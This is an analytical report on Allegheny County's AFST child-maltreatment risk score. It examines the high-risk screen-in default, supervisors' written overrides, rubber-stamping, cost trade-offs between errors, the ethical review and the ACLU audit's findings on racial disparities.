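# Mandatory screen-in rules and supervisor override in algorithm-assisted child protection

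## How a report of child maltreatment is screened with a risk score

In the United States, a child-protection case usually begins when someone calls a hotline to report a worry about a child. The report becomes a referral, which may name several children. Hotline staff either screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it without a visit. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite estimates that about a third of American children come into contact with the child-protection system before they turn 18, and that agencies screened in 54.5 percent of referrals in 2019.

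Some agencies now give hotline staff a computer-generated estimate of risk to help them decide whether to investigate a referral. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, has done so since August 2016. Its statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), scores referrals from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). If the score is high enough, the default decision is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must record a reason. This arrangement relies on people to catch the model's mistakes, but it is hard to establish whether they do or whether they mostly approve what the tool proposes.

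### Which referrals the score can affect

Pennsylvania sorts referrals into two legal classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, and also cover matters such as truancy and a parent's substance use. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), state law requires an investigation of every CPS referral. The investigation ends in a finding on whether abuse occurred, which can put the perpetrator on a state register called ChildLine. County staff may close a GPS referral without investigating it, and a GPS investigation cannot lead to registration. After investigating either kind of referral, the county may open a case, which means continuing services or supervision for the family.

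GPS referrals made up about 82 percent of the total after the tool was introduced. The software also computes a score for CPS referrals, but staff do not use it in screening, because the decision is already set by law. The default and the override therefore apply only to GPS referrals.

### One referral, from the call to the investigation

In a hypothetical case, a school counsellor phones about an eight-year-old girl who has come to class hungry and unwashed for several weeks. The girl lives with her mother and a fourteen-year-old brother. State staff classify the referral as general protective services (GPS) because the allegation is neglect, and the county then has to decide what to do with it.

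The call screener, the hotline worker who takes the report, questions the counsellor, checks the details against official records and adds anyone else in the household. She then looks the family up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and other public services. Suppose she finds two earlier referrals and a spell in jail for the father. She then runs the AFST with one click in the case-management system. The model uses only information she can already access, but Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that she may not have time to read it in detail or know how to weigh it. The work on a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

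Staff must generate the score before they finalise a decision. They cannot change it by hand, but they can report one that looks wrong. Some referrals get no score (about a tenth in April 2017), for instance because the county has only details such as age, gender and address for the people involved. Staff screen those referrals as they did before the tool existed.

In the invented case, the girl scores 12 and her brother 16. The calculation includes every child in the household, even those the caller did not mention as victims, but staff see only the highest score. The screen therefore shows the brother's 16, although the counsellor called about the girl. The screener adds her recommendation, and the supervisor considers it with the score and the details of the call before deciding. In this example, the supervisor screens the referral in.

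An investigator from a regional office now visits the home and talks to people who know the family, such as teachers and relatives. State law allows 60 days from receipt of the report. The investigator and her own supervisor can open a case during or after the investigation, and a court can order the children's removal if it finds an imminent and unresolved danger. Neither the investigator nor the court sees the score. One good reason to keep it from them is that the model predicts removal, and an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might look harder for grounds to remove the children, which would help the prediction come true. In 2019 the county was considering whether to change this policy. In its April 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still said that investigators and caseworkers work without the score.

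### What the number means

For each child on a referral, the model estimates the probability of placement, meaning that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if staff screen the referral in. To turn this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, order the child-referrals (one child on one referral) by predicted probability and divide them into twenty equal groups. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, the brother's 16 puts him above roughly three-quarters of scored child-referrals but does not directly give his odds of placement.

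The model estimates those odds from what happened to earlier families. In the researchers' test data, drawn from referrals that staff had investigated, around 55 percent of referrals with a child scoring 20 ended in a placement within two years. For the wider group that the county's high-risk rule would have flagged, the same document has two figures, about 43 percent in its text and 47.6 percent in a table. On either figure, more than half of the flagged referrals did not lead to placement. The model's ranking of cases is useful, but it leaves a good deal for a careful reader of the file to correct. Given one randomly chosen referral that ended in placement and one that did not, the model gave the first the higher score about 76 percent of the time.

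Some of what the screener knows is not used to calculate the score. The version introduced in late 2018 uses the allegation only as a category, such as "neglect" or "truancy". If the counsellor mentions that a grandmother moved in last week to look after the children, only the screener can take that into account. The first version did not use allegations. It also contained a second model, which predicted whether a family would be referred again after a screen-out, and staff saw the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the second model partly because repeated calls about the same issue, as in a custody dispute, could raise its scores.

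### Three screens and their cut-offs

Since late 2018, screeners have seen one of three displays. For most referrals, the display shows only the score, on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. The high-risk protocol replaces the score with a notice and sets the decision to screen in. The low-risk protocol also hides the score and recommends screening out.

| What staff see | Cut-offs published in April 2019 | Cut-offs described in April 2024 | What the screen requires |
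|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | All other scored referrals | All other scored referrals | Nothing by default; staff use their own judgment |
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and a child aged 16 or younger | Highest score 18 to 20, and a child younger than 16 | Screen in, unless a supervisor overrides with a written reason |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and every child at least 12 | Highest score 1 to 12, and every child at least 7 | Screen out by default; staff may still screen in |

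The high-risk cut-off has barely changed. The apparent change in the age limit may only be a difference in wording, because the 2019 document defines the group as "16 years or younger" while the notice it reproduces uses "under age 16". The county chose the original threshold with fatal and near-fatal injuries in mind. In 2019 Vaithianathan and colleagues put the share of referrals under the high-risk protocol at 24 percent, with 4 percent under the low-risk protocol and 72 percent under neither. Scores of 18 to 20 cover only the top 15 percent of child-referrals, but one high-scoring child is enough to place the whole household under the high-risk protocol.

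The low-risk protocol has expanded much more. Rittenhouse and colleagues date the wider version to October 2019. A limit of 12 covers the lower 60 percent of the scale, so "low-risk" now includes some children who score above the middle. In the invented family, the girl's age would have ruled out the low-risk protocol under the 2019 cut-offs, whatever the scores. Under the 2024 cut-offs, a score of 12 for her brother instead of 16 would trigger a recommendation to close the referral, and a score of 18 would trigger the default to investigate.

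The two defaults also differ in how easy they are to depart from. A supervisor must approve and justify screening out a high-risk referral. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screening in a low-risk one needs no supervisor's approval beyond the ordinary decision. The high-risk notice does not show the score, so staff cannot tell from it whether a child only just reached the cut-off or scored 20.

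The April 2024 cut-offs are the best guide to what is in force now. The current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as one that screeners and supervisors use, but lists no thresholds and does not mention the protocols. It also describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years", which is looser than the technical definition, based on placement. Placement is a court's response to danger, and a child can be harmed without being placed.

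### Overrides and rubber stamps

From 2016 to 2018 the county labelled its highest-scoring referrals "mandatory screen-ins". The name was misleading, since supervisors could screen these referrals out and did so with more than a third of them. The high-risk protocol replaced the label in late 2018. In this report, a "flagged referral" is one that came under either the label or the protocol, and "override" on its own means a supervisor's decision to screen out a flagged referral.

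Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. Rubber-stamping is the act of approving the default whether or not it is right for the case. One can occur without the other. A supervisor who distrusts the score may still approve every flag because she is short of time, or because she fears blame if she closes a referral and a child is then hurt. Approving a flag is not always rubber-stamping, since the supervisor may have read the file carefully and agreed.

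The supervisor is supposed to prevent two kinds of error. The first is a needless investigation, or false positive, in which an official enters the home of a family that posed no danger and questions the children's teachers and relatives. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* acknowledges that screening in the wrong children stigmatises them. The second is a missed danger, or false negative, in which staff close the referral and the child stays in a home where serious maltreatment continues. Screening in flagged referrals by default guards against missed dangers but leads to more needless investigations. A supervisor who overrides the default may spare a family a needless investigation, but risks missing a danger.

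How to weigh one error against the other is disputed. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that the harms and benefits of an investigation are unknown, but they argue that missed dangers are likely to be very harmful, and that investigating a high-risk family may help even when the child stays at home, because it can bring in services. Their argument is plausible, but two of the three researchers built the AFST under contract to the county, and a family that didn't want a visit might consider it more harmful than they do.

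### What would tell a check from a rubber stamp

If supervisors are checking the flag, they should override it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In symbols:

P(override | flag wrong) > P(override | flag right)

The number of overrides doesn't show whether a supervisor can tell which flags are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 flagged referrals, 40 need no investigation and 60 do. One supervisor overrides 10 of the 40 and 15 of the 60. Another overrides 22 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Both have overridden 25 flags, so both have a concurrence rate (the share of flagged referrals that supervisors screen in) of 75 percent. But the first supervisor overrides a quarter of the flags in each group, which is no better than choosing at random. The second corrects more than half of the wrong flags and screens out three referrals that needed investigation. A third supervisor who never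 overrides also fails to separate the two groups, but she is the only one of the three who would ordinarily be called a rubber stamp.

Applying the test to real referrals requires knowing which flags were wrong, and later events don't show this reliably. When a supervisor closes a referral, no one investigates it, so a real danger may stay hidden. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a missed danger when a child from a screened-out referral enters foster care within six months, which includes only cases that come to light again. When a referral is screened in and no placement follows, the flag may have been wrong, or the investigation may have brought help that made placement unnecessary.

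Miscalculated scores allow a cleaner comparison. If the software shows an 18 when the correct score is 9, researchers can establish the error without waiting to see what happens to the family. They can then check whether supervisors screened out a larger share of the referrals flagged by mistake than of those flagged correctly. The AFST had a fault of this kind in its first year. The comparison is still limited because a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. A supervisor who screens out a referral with a correct score of 19 after learning that the father in the records left years ago may be using the override as intended.

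## Why high scores trigger a default investigation and a written override

Supervisors can use an override as intended only if its purpose is settled. In documents published between 2017 and 2019, the county and its researchers gave the rule two purposes that are hard to achieve together: to stop staff from overlooking families with alarming histories, and to keep the score from determining the decision.

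The first purpose arose from how screening worked before August 2016, when staff had no scoring tool. They could open a family's records in the Data Warehouse, but the county could not ensure that they gave the same facts the same weight each time. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, give the example of a father's recent contact with the criminal justice system, which might count towards an investigation of one child and play no part in the decision about another. The researchers then used the model to score past referrals and found that staff had screened out a quarter of the group with the highest placement scores, which gave the county a specific set of decisions to worry about. Some of those decisions may have been right, because staff knew details of the calls that the model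 did not use.

The hotline already had mandatory steps before the county launched the tool. Staff could not screen out a GPS referral involving a child of six or younger without first doing a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child. At launch, the county loosened this rule so that age alone required a visit only for children of three or younger. It kept or added other triggers, such as a fourth referral in two years with no earlier investigation.

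The county could have used another simple rule of this kind instead of a score, and Vaithianathan and colleagues tested several. One flagged every referral involving someone who had appeared in at least two others during the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to a placement within two years. Among the same number of referrals from the top of the model's ranking, 27 percent did. The test somewhat favours the model, because the researchers had trained it to predict placement, the same outcome they used to judge it, but none of the simple rules came close to matching it.

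### A cut-off chosen with child deaths in mind

The county still had to decide how far down the ranking to make investigation the default. Its leaders cared most about "Act 33" cases, the deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment that officials review under the Pennsylvania law of that name. These cases were too rare to train a model on, so the county used them to set the cut-off instead, choosing a placement score that would capture as many of the children involved as possible.

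The first version of the tool sorted referrals into four classes. Vaithianathan and colleagues give these figures for them, calculated from past referrals:

| Class | Share of referrals | Act 33 cases | Placed within two years | Screened in under earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 7 | 1.8% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 19 | 4.4% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 37 | 8.9% | 49% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 60 | 22.3% | 75% |

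The flagged group made up 24 percent of referrals and included 60 of the 123 Act 33 cases (49 percent), about twice as many as a random quarter of referrals would have included. Slightly more than half of the cases the county most wanted to catch therefore fell below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them, and flagging every family would have caught them all, so "as many as possible" must have meant as many as the county could catch with a tolerable number of investigations. The researchers do not explain how the county decided what number was tolerable.

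The 49 percent should not be read as the share of deaths that the rule could prevent, because in many of the 123 cases the referral came at the same time as the injury or after it. A referral made after a child's death may also score higher because of what followed, such as the removal of a brother or sister. Vaithianathan and colleagues found only 18 referrals made more than 50 days before the incident, a gap they required so that the incident would be new and not part of the original complaint. Half of these referrals scored 15 or more. The flag requires a score of 18, so it would have caught nine of them at most. The researchers used the Act 33 cases as markers of high-risk families and did not claim that an investigation would have saved these children.

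The cases are reasonable evidence that the top of the ranking contains more families in serious trouble than the rest, but weak evidence for setting the threshold at 18 rather than 17 or 19. There were so few early warnings that one or two more or fewer would change the result.

### What each error has to cost

The two errors that a supervisor can make, missing a danger and ordering a needless investigation, give a way to test the cut-off. Let p be the chance that a referral involves a real danger, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Screening in is then the better choice when

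p × (cost of a missed danger) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless investigation)

Dividing both sides shows how much worse a missed danger has to be:

cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a needless investigation > (1 − p) ÷ p

If we use placement within two years as a stand-in for danger, p is 22.3 percent in the flagged group, and 77.7 divided by 22.3 is about 3.5. Investigating every flagged referral therefore makes sense, on average, only if a missed danger is at least about 3.5 times as bad as a needless investigation. Many people would readily accept that ratio when thinking of a badly injured child, but they might hesitate when thinking of a mother whose children's teachers now know that an investigator has been asking about her. The researchers discuss this trade-off and note that investigations can harm families as well as bring them services, but they don't assign a numerical weight to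 either error.

The same formula shows why a supervisor may need to override a default based only on what the model could calculate from the records. Suppose the county thinks a missed danger is five times as bad as a needless investigation. The break-even point is then a p of one in six, or about 17 percent, so an average flagged referral at 22 percent should go to an investigator. Now suppose the supervisor learns that the man whose jail record raised the score moved to another state two years ago, and she judges that the real chance is nearer 10 percent. She should screen the referral out, even though she accepts the county's five-to-one weighting.

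The 22.3 percent is an average over the flagged group, including families with a score of 20. A cut-off has to be justified for the referrals that only just reach it, which are less likely than average to end in placement. If 15 percent of referrals scoring 18 led to placement (an invented figure), a missed danger would have to be almost six times as bad as an unnecessary investigation to justify flagging them. For the unflagged referrals in the "high" class, where the rate was 8.9 percent, it would have to be about ten times as bad. The county could therefore defend a cut-off at 18 while rejecting a lower one, but the figure of 3.5 understates how much worse a missed danger must be to justify that cut-off.

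The required ratio also depends on how referrals are counted. In the 2018 model's test data, 47.6 percent of flagged referrals led to a placement, which lowers the ratio to about 1.1. Much of this drop may come from the counting, because Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the 2018 model only on referrals that staff had investigated, and counted a referral as leading to a placement if any child on it was placed. The 2017 figure included referrals that staff had screened out.

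If death or near-death were the only danger that mattered, the ratio would be far higher. The 2017 researchers put the overall chance of an Act 33 event at about 0.1 percent in their data. If the rate in the flagged group was about double that, a missed danger would need to be roughly 500 times as bad as a needless investigation to justify investigating. That ratio isn't absurd when a child's life is at stake, but the argument is very different from the one about placement. The county chose its cut-off with deaths in mind while using a score that predicts placement.

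### Whether placement can stand in for harm

The researchers chose to predict placement largely because the alternatives were worse. Deaths were too rare to model, and a General Protective Services (GPS) investigation does not produce a meaningful official finding on whether neglect happened. Placement is common enough to predict, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions* argues that it is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. This argument is only partly convincing, because a case reaches a judge after agency staff have investigated it and asked for a removal. Placement therefore still depends on what the agency notices and whom it visits.

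To check whether the score also tracked injuries, the 2017 team linked referrals to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Among children whose highest placement score was 20, 3.14 percent had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. The difference was much smaller for accidental falls (5.25 compared with 3.79 percent). A score that tracks maltreatment should show this pattern, because it should be much more strongly related to assaults than to accidents. However, the records covered visits both before and after the referral, so some of the assaults may have led to the referral that produced the score.

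Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at hospital visits that followed a referral for the 2018 model. The odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children on high-risk referrals as for other children. They also checked cancer, which a measure of maltreatment should not predict, and found no clear link for all children together. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injury. They concluded that the tool picked out only children at risk of abuse-related injury, but their figures for non-Black children don't support that. Cancer cases are rare and the estimate is imprecise, but families with high scores may also simply use this hospital more.

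The score is probably related to harm, but less strongly than its link with placement suggests. Supervisors who follow the flag therefore don't necessarily protect a child, nor do they necessarily leave one to be hurt when they screen out a referral that would have led to placement.

### Two aims for the same rule

In the same 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave a second reason for introducing the default and the written justification. It was concerned that the score would have "too much power" over decisions.

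This remedy seems odd at first, because making investigation automatic above a certain score gives the score more power. The county did not explain its reasoning. It may have been comparing the default with a binding rule, under which no supervisor could have screened out a family that scored 18. It may also have wanted the score to carry official weight only at the ends of the scale, leaving staff full discretion over the other 72 percent of referrals. Either would explain the remark, but the default still pushes a supervisor with a flagged referral toward investigation.

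In the same answer, the county complained that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and said it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Elsewhere in the document, when asked whether caseworkers would be afraid to defy the score, it cited a first-year concurrence rate of 63 percent as evidence that the tool did not dictate decisions. The county thus used low concurrence to answer concerns about staff obeying the tool, despite treating it as a problem when the concern was missed children.

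The two aims call for different measures of success. If the rule exists to stop staff from overlooking high risk, every override is a possible failure and the county should want fewer of them, but if it exists to keep people in charge, some overrides have to happen. The county could satisfy both aims only by looking at which flags supervisors reject, and it did not set that as a goal in 2019.

By April 2024, the list of objectives no longer mentioned the worry about power. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) named three objectives: fewer missed signs of future maltreatment, fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and more consistent use of data by screeners. It still stressed that staff have discretion in every case. The second objective gives supervisors a reason to override a flag that looks wrong, but the third makes overrides harder to justify,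 because supervisors using their own judgment will sometimes disagree about similar files.

### What the rule adds to a supervisor's existing power

Supervisors had authority over screening even without an override. According to the county's 2019 answers, supervisors make every decision to screen in or screen out, and have full discretion whatever the score. Staff also learned in training before the launch that they could still screen out referrals with high scores and screen in those with low ones. Yet the 2017 methodology report described the rule as one under which call screeners "would be required to accept" the flagged referrals. This raises the question of what the mandatory label was supposed to change.

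In an ordinary referral, the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor decides whether to investigate. When a high score triggers the mandatory screen-in rule, the software sets the decision to screen in before the supervisor has formed a view. If she is busy and does nothing, an investigator goes to the house.

The new rule also required extra explanation only from supervisors who rejected the flag. Staff had been recording reasons for screening referrals out long before the tool existed, for instance that the information did not meet the legal definition of maltreatment. Under the rule, a supervisor also had to explain why she disagreed with the flag.

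Requiring a written reason for an override may well improve decisions. A supervisor who must explain why a high-risk family needs no visit will probably read the file more closely, and may discover while writing that her reason is weak. But the requirement also makes it easier to agree with the default than to disagree. On a busy afternoon, a supervisor with a good reason to override might still let the default stand, because the explanation would take her ten minutes and she loses nothing if the investigation is needless. A signed override would also add to her fear of blame if a child were later hurt, whereas accepting the default leaves no such document.

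According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the county documents and reviews all overrides. They do not specify who carries out the review, what the reviewer looks for or what happens when the reviewer disagrees, and the county's 2019 answers do not cover this either. The county could learn a great deal from the reviews. For example, if supervisors kept writing that the record belonged to a relative who had left the household, the researchers could look for a fault in the data. However, because only overrides are reviewed, the rule guards against careless disagreement much better than against careless approval. A supervisor who approves a wrong flag without reading the file leaves no written reason, and on paper her decision looks the same as that of a colleague who spent half an hour on the case and agreed.

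### The lighter default for low scores

The low-risk protocol, added in the 2018 redesign, sets the opposite default, but staff need to do less to depart from it. Sources differ on how much less. In 2019 the county described it as a similar default that staff had to override if they wanted an investigation, but didn't mention a written justification. Vaithianathan and colleagues, writing in the same month, listed it as a recommendation to screen out, and the on-screen notice also only recommended this. In 2024 the county again described both protocols as defaults set by the software. These accounts are all consistent with a rule that supervisors must write a justification only when they close a high-risk referral.

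Weighing the harm of a missed danger against the harm of a needless investigation supports different defaults for low-risk and high-risk referrals. In the researchers' test data for the new model, 7.6 percent of low-risk referrals led to a placement. Screening these referrals out is better, on average, unless a missed danger is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless investigation. For high-risk referrals, screening in is better, on average, if a missed danger is more than about 1.1 times as bad. Anyone who puts the ratio between those two figures can accept both defaults, and the range is wide.

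These figures are also averages, and the range would be narrower for referrals nearest each cut-off. The county has since widened the low-risk group to include higher scores and younger children, so the 7.6 percent figure no longer describes it. But even at that rate, about one "low-risk" referral in thirteen ended with a child in placement, so it makes sense to let a worried screener send an investigator without first writing a justification.

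If staff need a written reason to close a high-risk referral but can open a low-risk one without giving a reason, the requirement favours investigation at both ends of the scale. This suits the aim of catching dangers that would otherwise be missed, but does little for the county's stated aim of sparing families intrusive visits when maltreatment is unlikely.

### The redesign of 2018

The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, partly for practical reasons, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The format of public-benefits records no longer matched the data used for the original model, and the definitions of mental-health diagnoses had changed. So the researchers removed the benefits data and most of the diagnosis data, and added birth records.

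They also changed the statistical method. In early 2017 they had recommended adding a second flag based on a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, because in their tests it identified 77 percent of the children who were later placed, against 58 percent for the existing model. They later found that they had overstated the original model's accuracy by putting some siblings in the training data and others in the test data, so the test partly measured accuracy on families already used in training. After they kept each referral's children together, the random forest did hardly any better than LASSO, a simpler method that gives each useful fact a fixed weight and drops the rest. They chose LASSO, partly because it was easier to check for errors.

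Dropping the re-referral model removed a source of confusion. The old screen showed staff the higher of the re-referral and placement scores, but only the placement score could trigger the mandatory label. A family with a re-referral score of 20 and a placement score of 10 would have appeared as a 20 without the label, while another family shown as an 18 could have had it.

Adding the current allegations to the model did more to change how the score related to staff's own judgment. In the original design, the model summarized the family's history and long-term risk, while the screener assessed what the caller was reporting now. Trainers told staff that the score did not reflect the current allegation. A supervisor therefore had a clear reason to override a high score if she found the history worrying but the complaint trivial.

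Screening staff asked for allegations to be included in the model, and the county agreed because this would increase their confidence in the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues thought that leaving allegations out might have made the first version less believable to people who had always relied heavily on them. But including them means that the score and the supervisor's judgment now overlap. A supervisor who overrides a flag because the complaint is only about truancy is counting a fact the model has already used, and she cannot tell how much it changed the score. The model uses only the category of the complaint, so its details are still left to her.

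The redesign also removed the score from the screen for flagged referrals. In the first version, staff saw both the score and the mandatory label. The county said the new display was meant to show the new protocols and remind staff that they were using a new version, but neither reason explains why the score had to be hidden. Hiding it may keep a supervisor from agreeing to a screen-in out of alarm at a 20. It also withholds useful information from her, because a doubtful record in the file is a much better reason to override an 18 than a 20.

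### The ethical review

Before launching the tool, the county commissioned a review from the philosopher Tim Dare and the social-work scholar Eileen Gambrill. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they judged it ethically appropriate to go ahead, subject to their recommendations. They added that not using the most accurate measure of risk would raise significant ethical problems.

Their main argument was that any cut-off will wrongly flag some families and miss some children, but so will a hotline worker with no score, and staff have to decide either way. They believed that predictive models make fewer errors than experienced professionals, and that the models' error rates are easier to measure and allow for, so they thought the county should judge the tool against existing practice rather than perfection. This is a sound argument for giving staff a good prediction, but it doesn't support a default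 that makes them justify disagreeing with it. The county could have shown them the score and left the decision to them, as it did with most referrals.

Dare and Gambrill came closest to discussing the rule when they considered how to soften the effect of wrong flags. They recommended letting experienced professionals judge how to respond to a high score, and suggested that mandated home visits would give them room to do so. They expected the investigator who visits the family to correct a wrong score, and did not discuss a supervisor's override. They also thought that a family's long record with the agency may overstate its risk if the record reflects racial bias, but considered this less serious than in policing because a high score leads to a closer look and to help. On that view, a needless visit is part of the remedy for a wrong score, whereas a supervisor's override is meant to prevent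 the visit. Their argument will persuade readers to the extent that they believe families experience an investigation as help.

They also warned about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and recommended training against it. They observed that people tend to regard harm from failing to act as less serious than harm from acting. Under the default, this tendency favors investigation, whether or not the county planned it. Once the software has set a referral to "screen in", doing nothing leads to an investigation, where previously it led to none, and a supervisor who wants to spare the family has to act.

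The county accepted the conclusions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) described three hours of training built around realistic cases, limits on who could see the score, and contracts for two outside evaluations. It also stated that under official policy the score should "never override the workers' clinical judgment" about whether to investigate, although the mandatory screen-in was already in force. That policy is consistent with the mandatory screen-in only if the supervisor's freedom to reject the flag is enough to protect her judgment. The policy did not indicate that she would have to defend that judgment in writing in some cases and not in others.

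Vaithianathan and colleagues list both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the 2014 contract to build the tool, although the county called them an independent team. The county's 2019 publications mention them only as reviewers, not as part of the research team. Their favourable verdict therefore deserves less weight than one from outsiders, though their tie to the winning bid doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and they did raise real difficulties about stigma, race and weak services.

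### An outside audit of the choices behind the flag

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, published a more critical examination by Gerchick and colleagues. *The Devil is in the Details* treats the technical choices behind the AFST as policy decisions that no one debated in public. The auditors used records the county supplied, mostly of referrals from 2010 to 2014, and the weights of the model in use in 2021.

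One of these choices was to turn probabilities into a rank from 1 to 20. The auditors point to earlier research in which fewer than half of the individuals with the top score were removed from home, yet a 20 sounds like near-certainty. A label such as "high risk" adds to that impression because it doesn't include how often the prediction is wrong.

The auditors paid most attention to the use of the highest score among a family's children. They described a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively, in which the call is about the five-year-old. If staff saw all three scores, or only the five-year-old's, that child's score would not look alarming. Under the county's policy, however, the fifteen-year-old's score places the whole family under the high-risk protocol.

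Larger families are at a disadvantage because they are more likely to include a child with a high score. About 15 percent of child-referrals score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). The actual chance is lower because siblings share parents and records, which makes their scores similar.

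The high-risk protocol also applies unevenly by race. When the auditors compared individual children's scores, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each score except 1 and 20. Under the household rule, the protocol applied to 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

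The county's policy of assessing everyone on a referral is older than the tool, and its frontline staff had told the developers that the label of "victim" was somewhat arbitrary, since parental drug use or homelessness affects the whole family. That is a good reason not to rely on the alleged victim's score alone, but a weaker reason for letting the highest score decide the default, because staff can assess three children without treating them all as if they had the highest score. Showing the individual scores would let a supervisor see at once that the flag came from a teenager whom the caller had not mentioned.

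The auditors also tested how much some of the more contentious data improved the model. When they retrained it without juvenile probation records, its accuracy on the developers' measure barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such records who came under the high-risk protocol fell by more than 10 percent. They also found that, among people whose data were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a record of using public mental-health or addiction services scored up to three points higher. A family that paid for private treatment would not have such a record. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, so that a decision staff would have made freely becomes one that a supervisor must justify changing.

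The model counts whether certain people on the referral have ever been in the county jail, however long ago and whether or not a court convicted them. In the auditors' data, 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of other households included someone with such a record. Parents can do nothing now to change it. A supervisor who considers an arrest from fifteen years ago irrelevant can override the flag, but she has to suspect that the arrest raised the score, because the notice on her screen does not show what raised it.

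The auditors asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received none when they published. The developers had already answered part of the argument about race in 2019, when Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that Black children under the high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to be placed as Black children without it. The figure for non-Black children was 3.2, so the flag distinguished children who were more likely to be placed about equally well in both groups. The auditors would reply that placement is itself a decision of the system they are criticising, and that a tool which helps choose whom the agency investigates also shapes the placements later used to judge it. In 2024 the county argued from studies of actual screening decisions that the AFST had reduced racial disparities. That may be true without contradicting the auditors' finding, because they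 measured whom the rule flags, and supervisors can screen out some of those families before an investigator visits.

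## How often supervisors override the rule

Supervisors screen out a large minority of the referrals that the rule flags. The fullest count covers December 2016 to November 2018, when the county still called the flag a mandatory screen-in. Allegheny County Department of Human Services published these percentages in its 2019 answers, except for the last column, which multiplies the other two:

| Score class | Screened in | Of those, accepted for services | Accepted per 100 referrals received |
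|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | 61% | 45% | 27 |
| High | 47% | 41% | 19 |
| Medium | 42% | 37% | 16 |
| Low | 31% | 35% | 11 |
| No score | 23% | 29% | 7 |
| All | 41.4% | 39.1% | 16 |

"Accepted for services" means that the county opened a case after investigating.

Supervisors overrode 39 percent of flags. The county received 11,751 General Protective Services (GPS) referrals in 2017. If 24 percent of them were flagged, as in the researchers' historical data, supervisors overrode roughly 1,100 flags a year, or three a day. Overriding the default was routine, even though each override required a written reason.

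There is also no sign that supervisors deferred to the flag more as they got used to it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) reports a concurrence rate of 63 percent for the tool's first year, August 2016 to August 2017. The two periods overlap and the difference is small, but growing deference would have pushed the later figure up. The first-year figure also covers a slightly different mix of families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that until the end of November 2016 the software scored a referral only if it could match one of the children to county records.

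The differences in the acceptance column are surprisingly small. Investigators, who did not see the score, opened cases on 45 percent of the flagged referrals they looked into and 35 percent of the low-scoring ones. But staff screened in fewer than a third of low-scoring referrals, presumably those where something in the call worried them, so the investigated families probably had more problems than low-scoring families as a whole. The small gap therefore doesn't show that low-scoring families in general are nearly as troubled as flagged ones.

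### No clear figure since 2018

The 61 percent figure is for the old mandatory label, and an override rate for the high-risk protocol that replaced it is hard to find. In its April 2024 summary of research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that supervisors override the defaults "regularly" but gave no number. The summary includes a graph of screen-in rates by score for July 2019 to December 2020, but the graph does not separate out referrals under the protocol, which also depends on the children's ages. The county's current web page gives no rate either.

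The 2024 summary cites *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) for the finding that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. The county's own counts imply 37 percent for the first year and 39 percent for the two-year period, and the summary does not explain the difference. The lower figure may include Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals, which the law requires the county to investigate. But if a fifth of flagged referrals were CPS, including them would lower a 39 percent override rate only to about 31 percent. The county's counts are the better guide because they come with dates and a breakdown by score class.

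A new rate would not be directly comparable with the old one. The published definition of the mandatory label had no age condition, whereas the high-risk protocol applies only if the referral includes a child below about 16. The redesigned model also uses the type of allegation. Both changes could raise concurrence even if supervisors judged each family as before.

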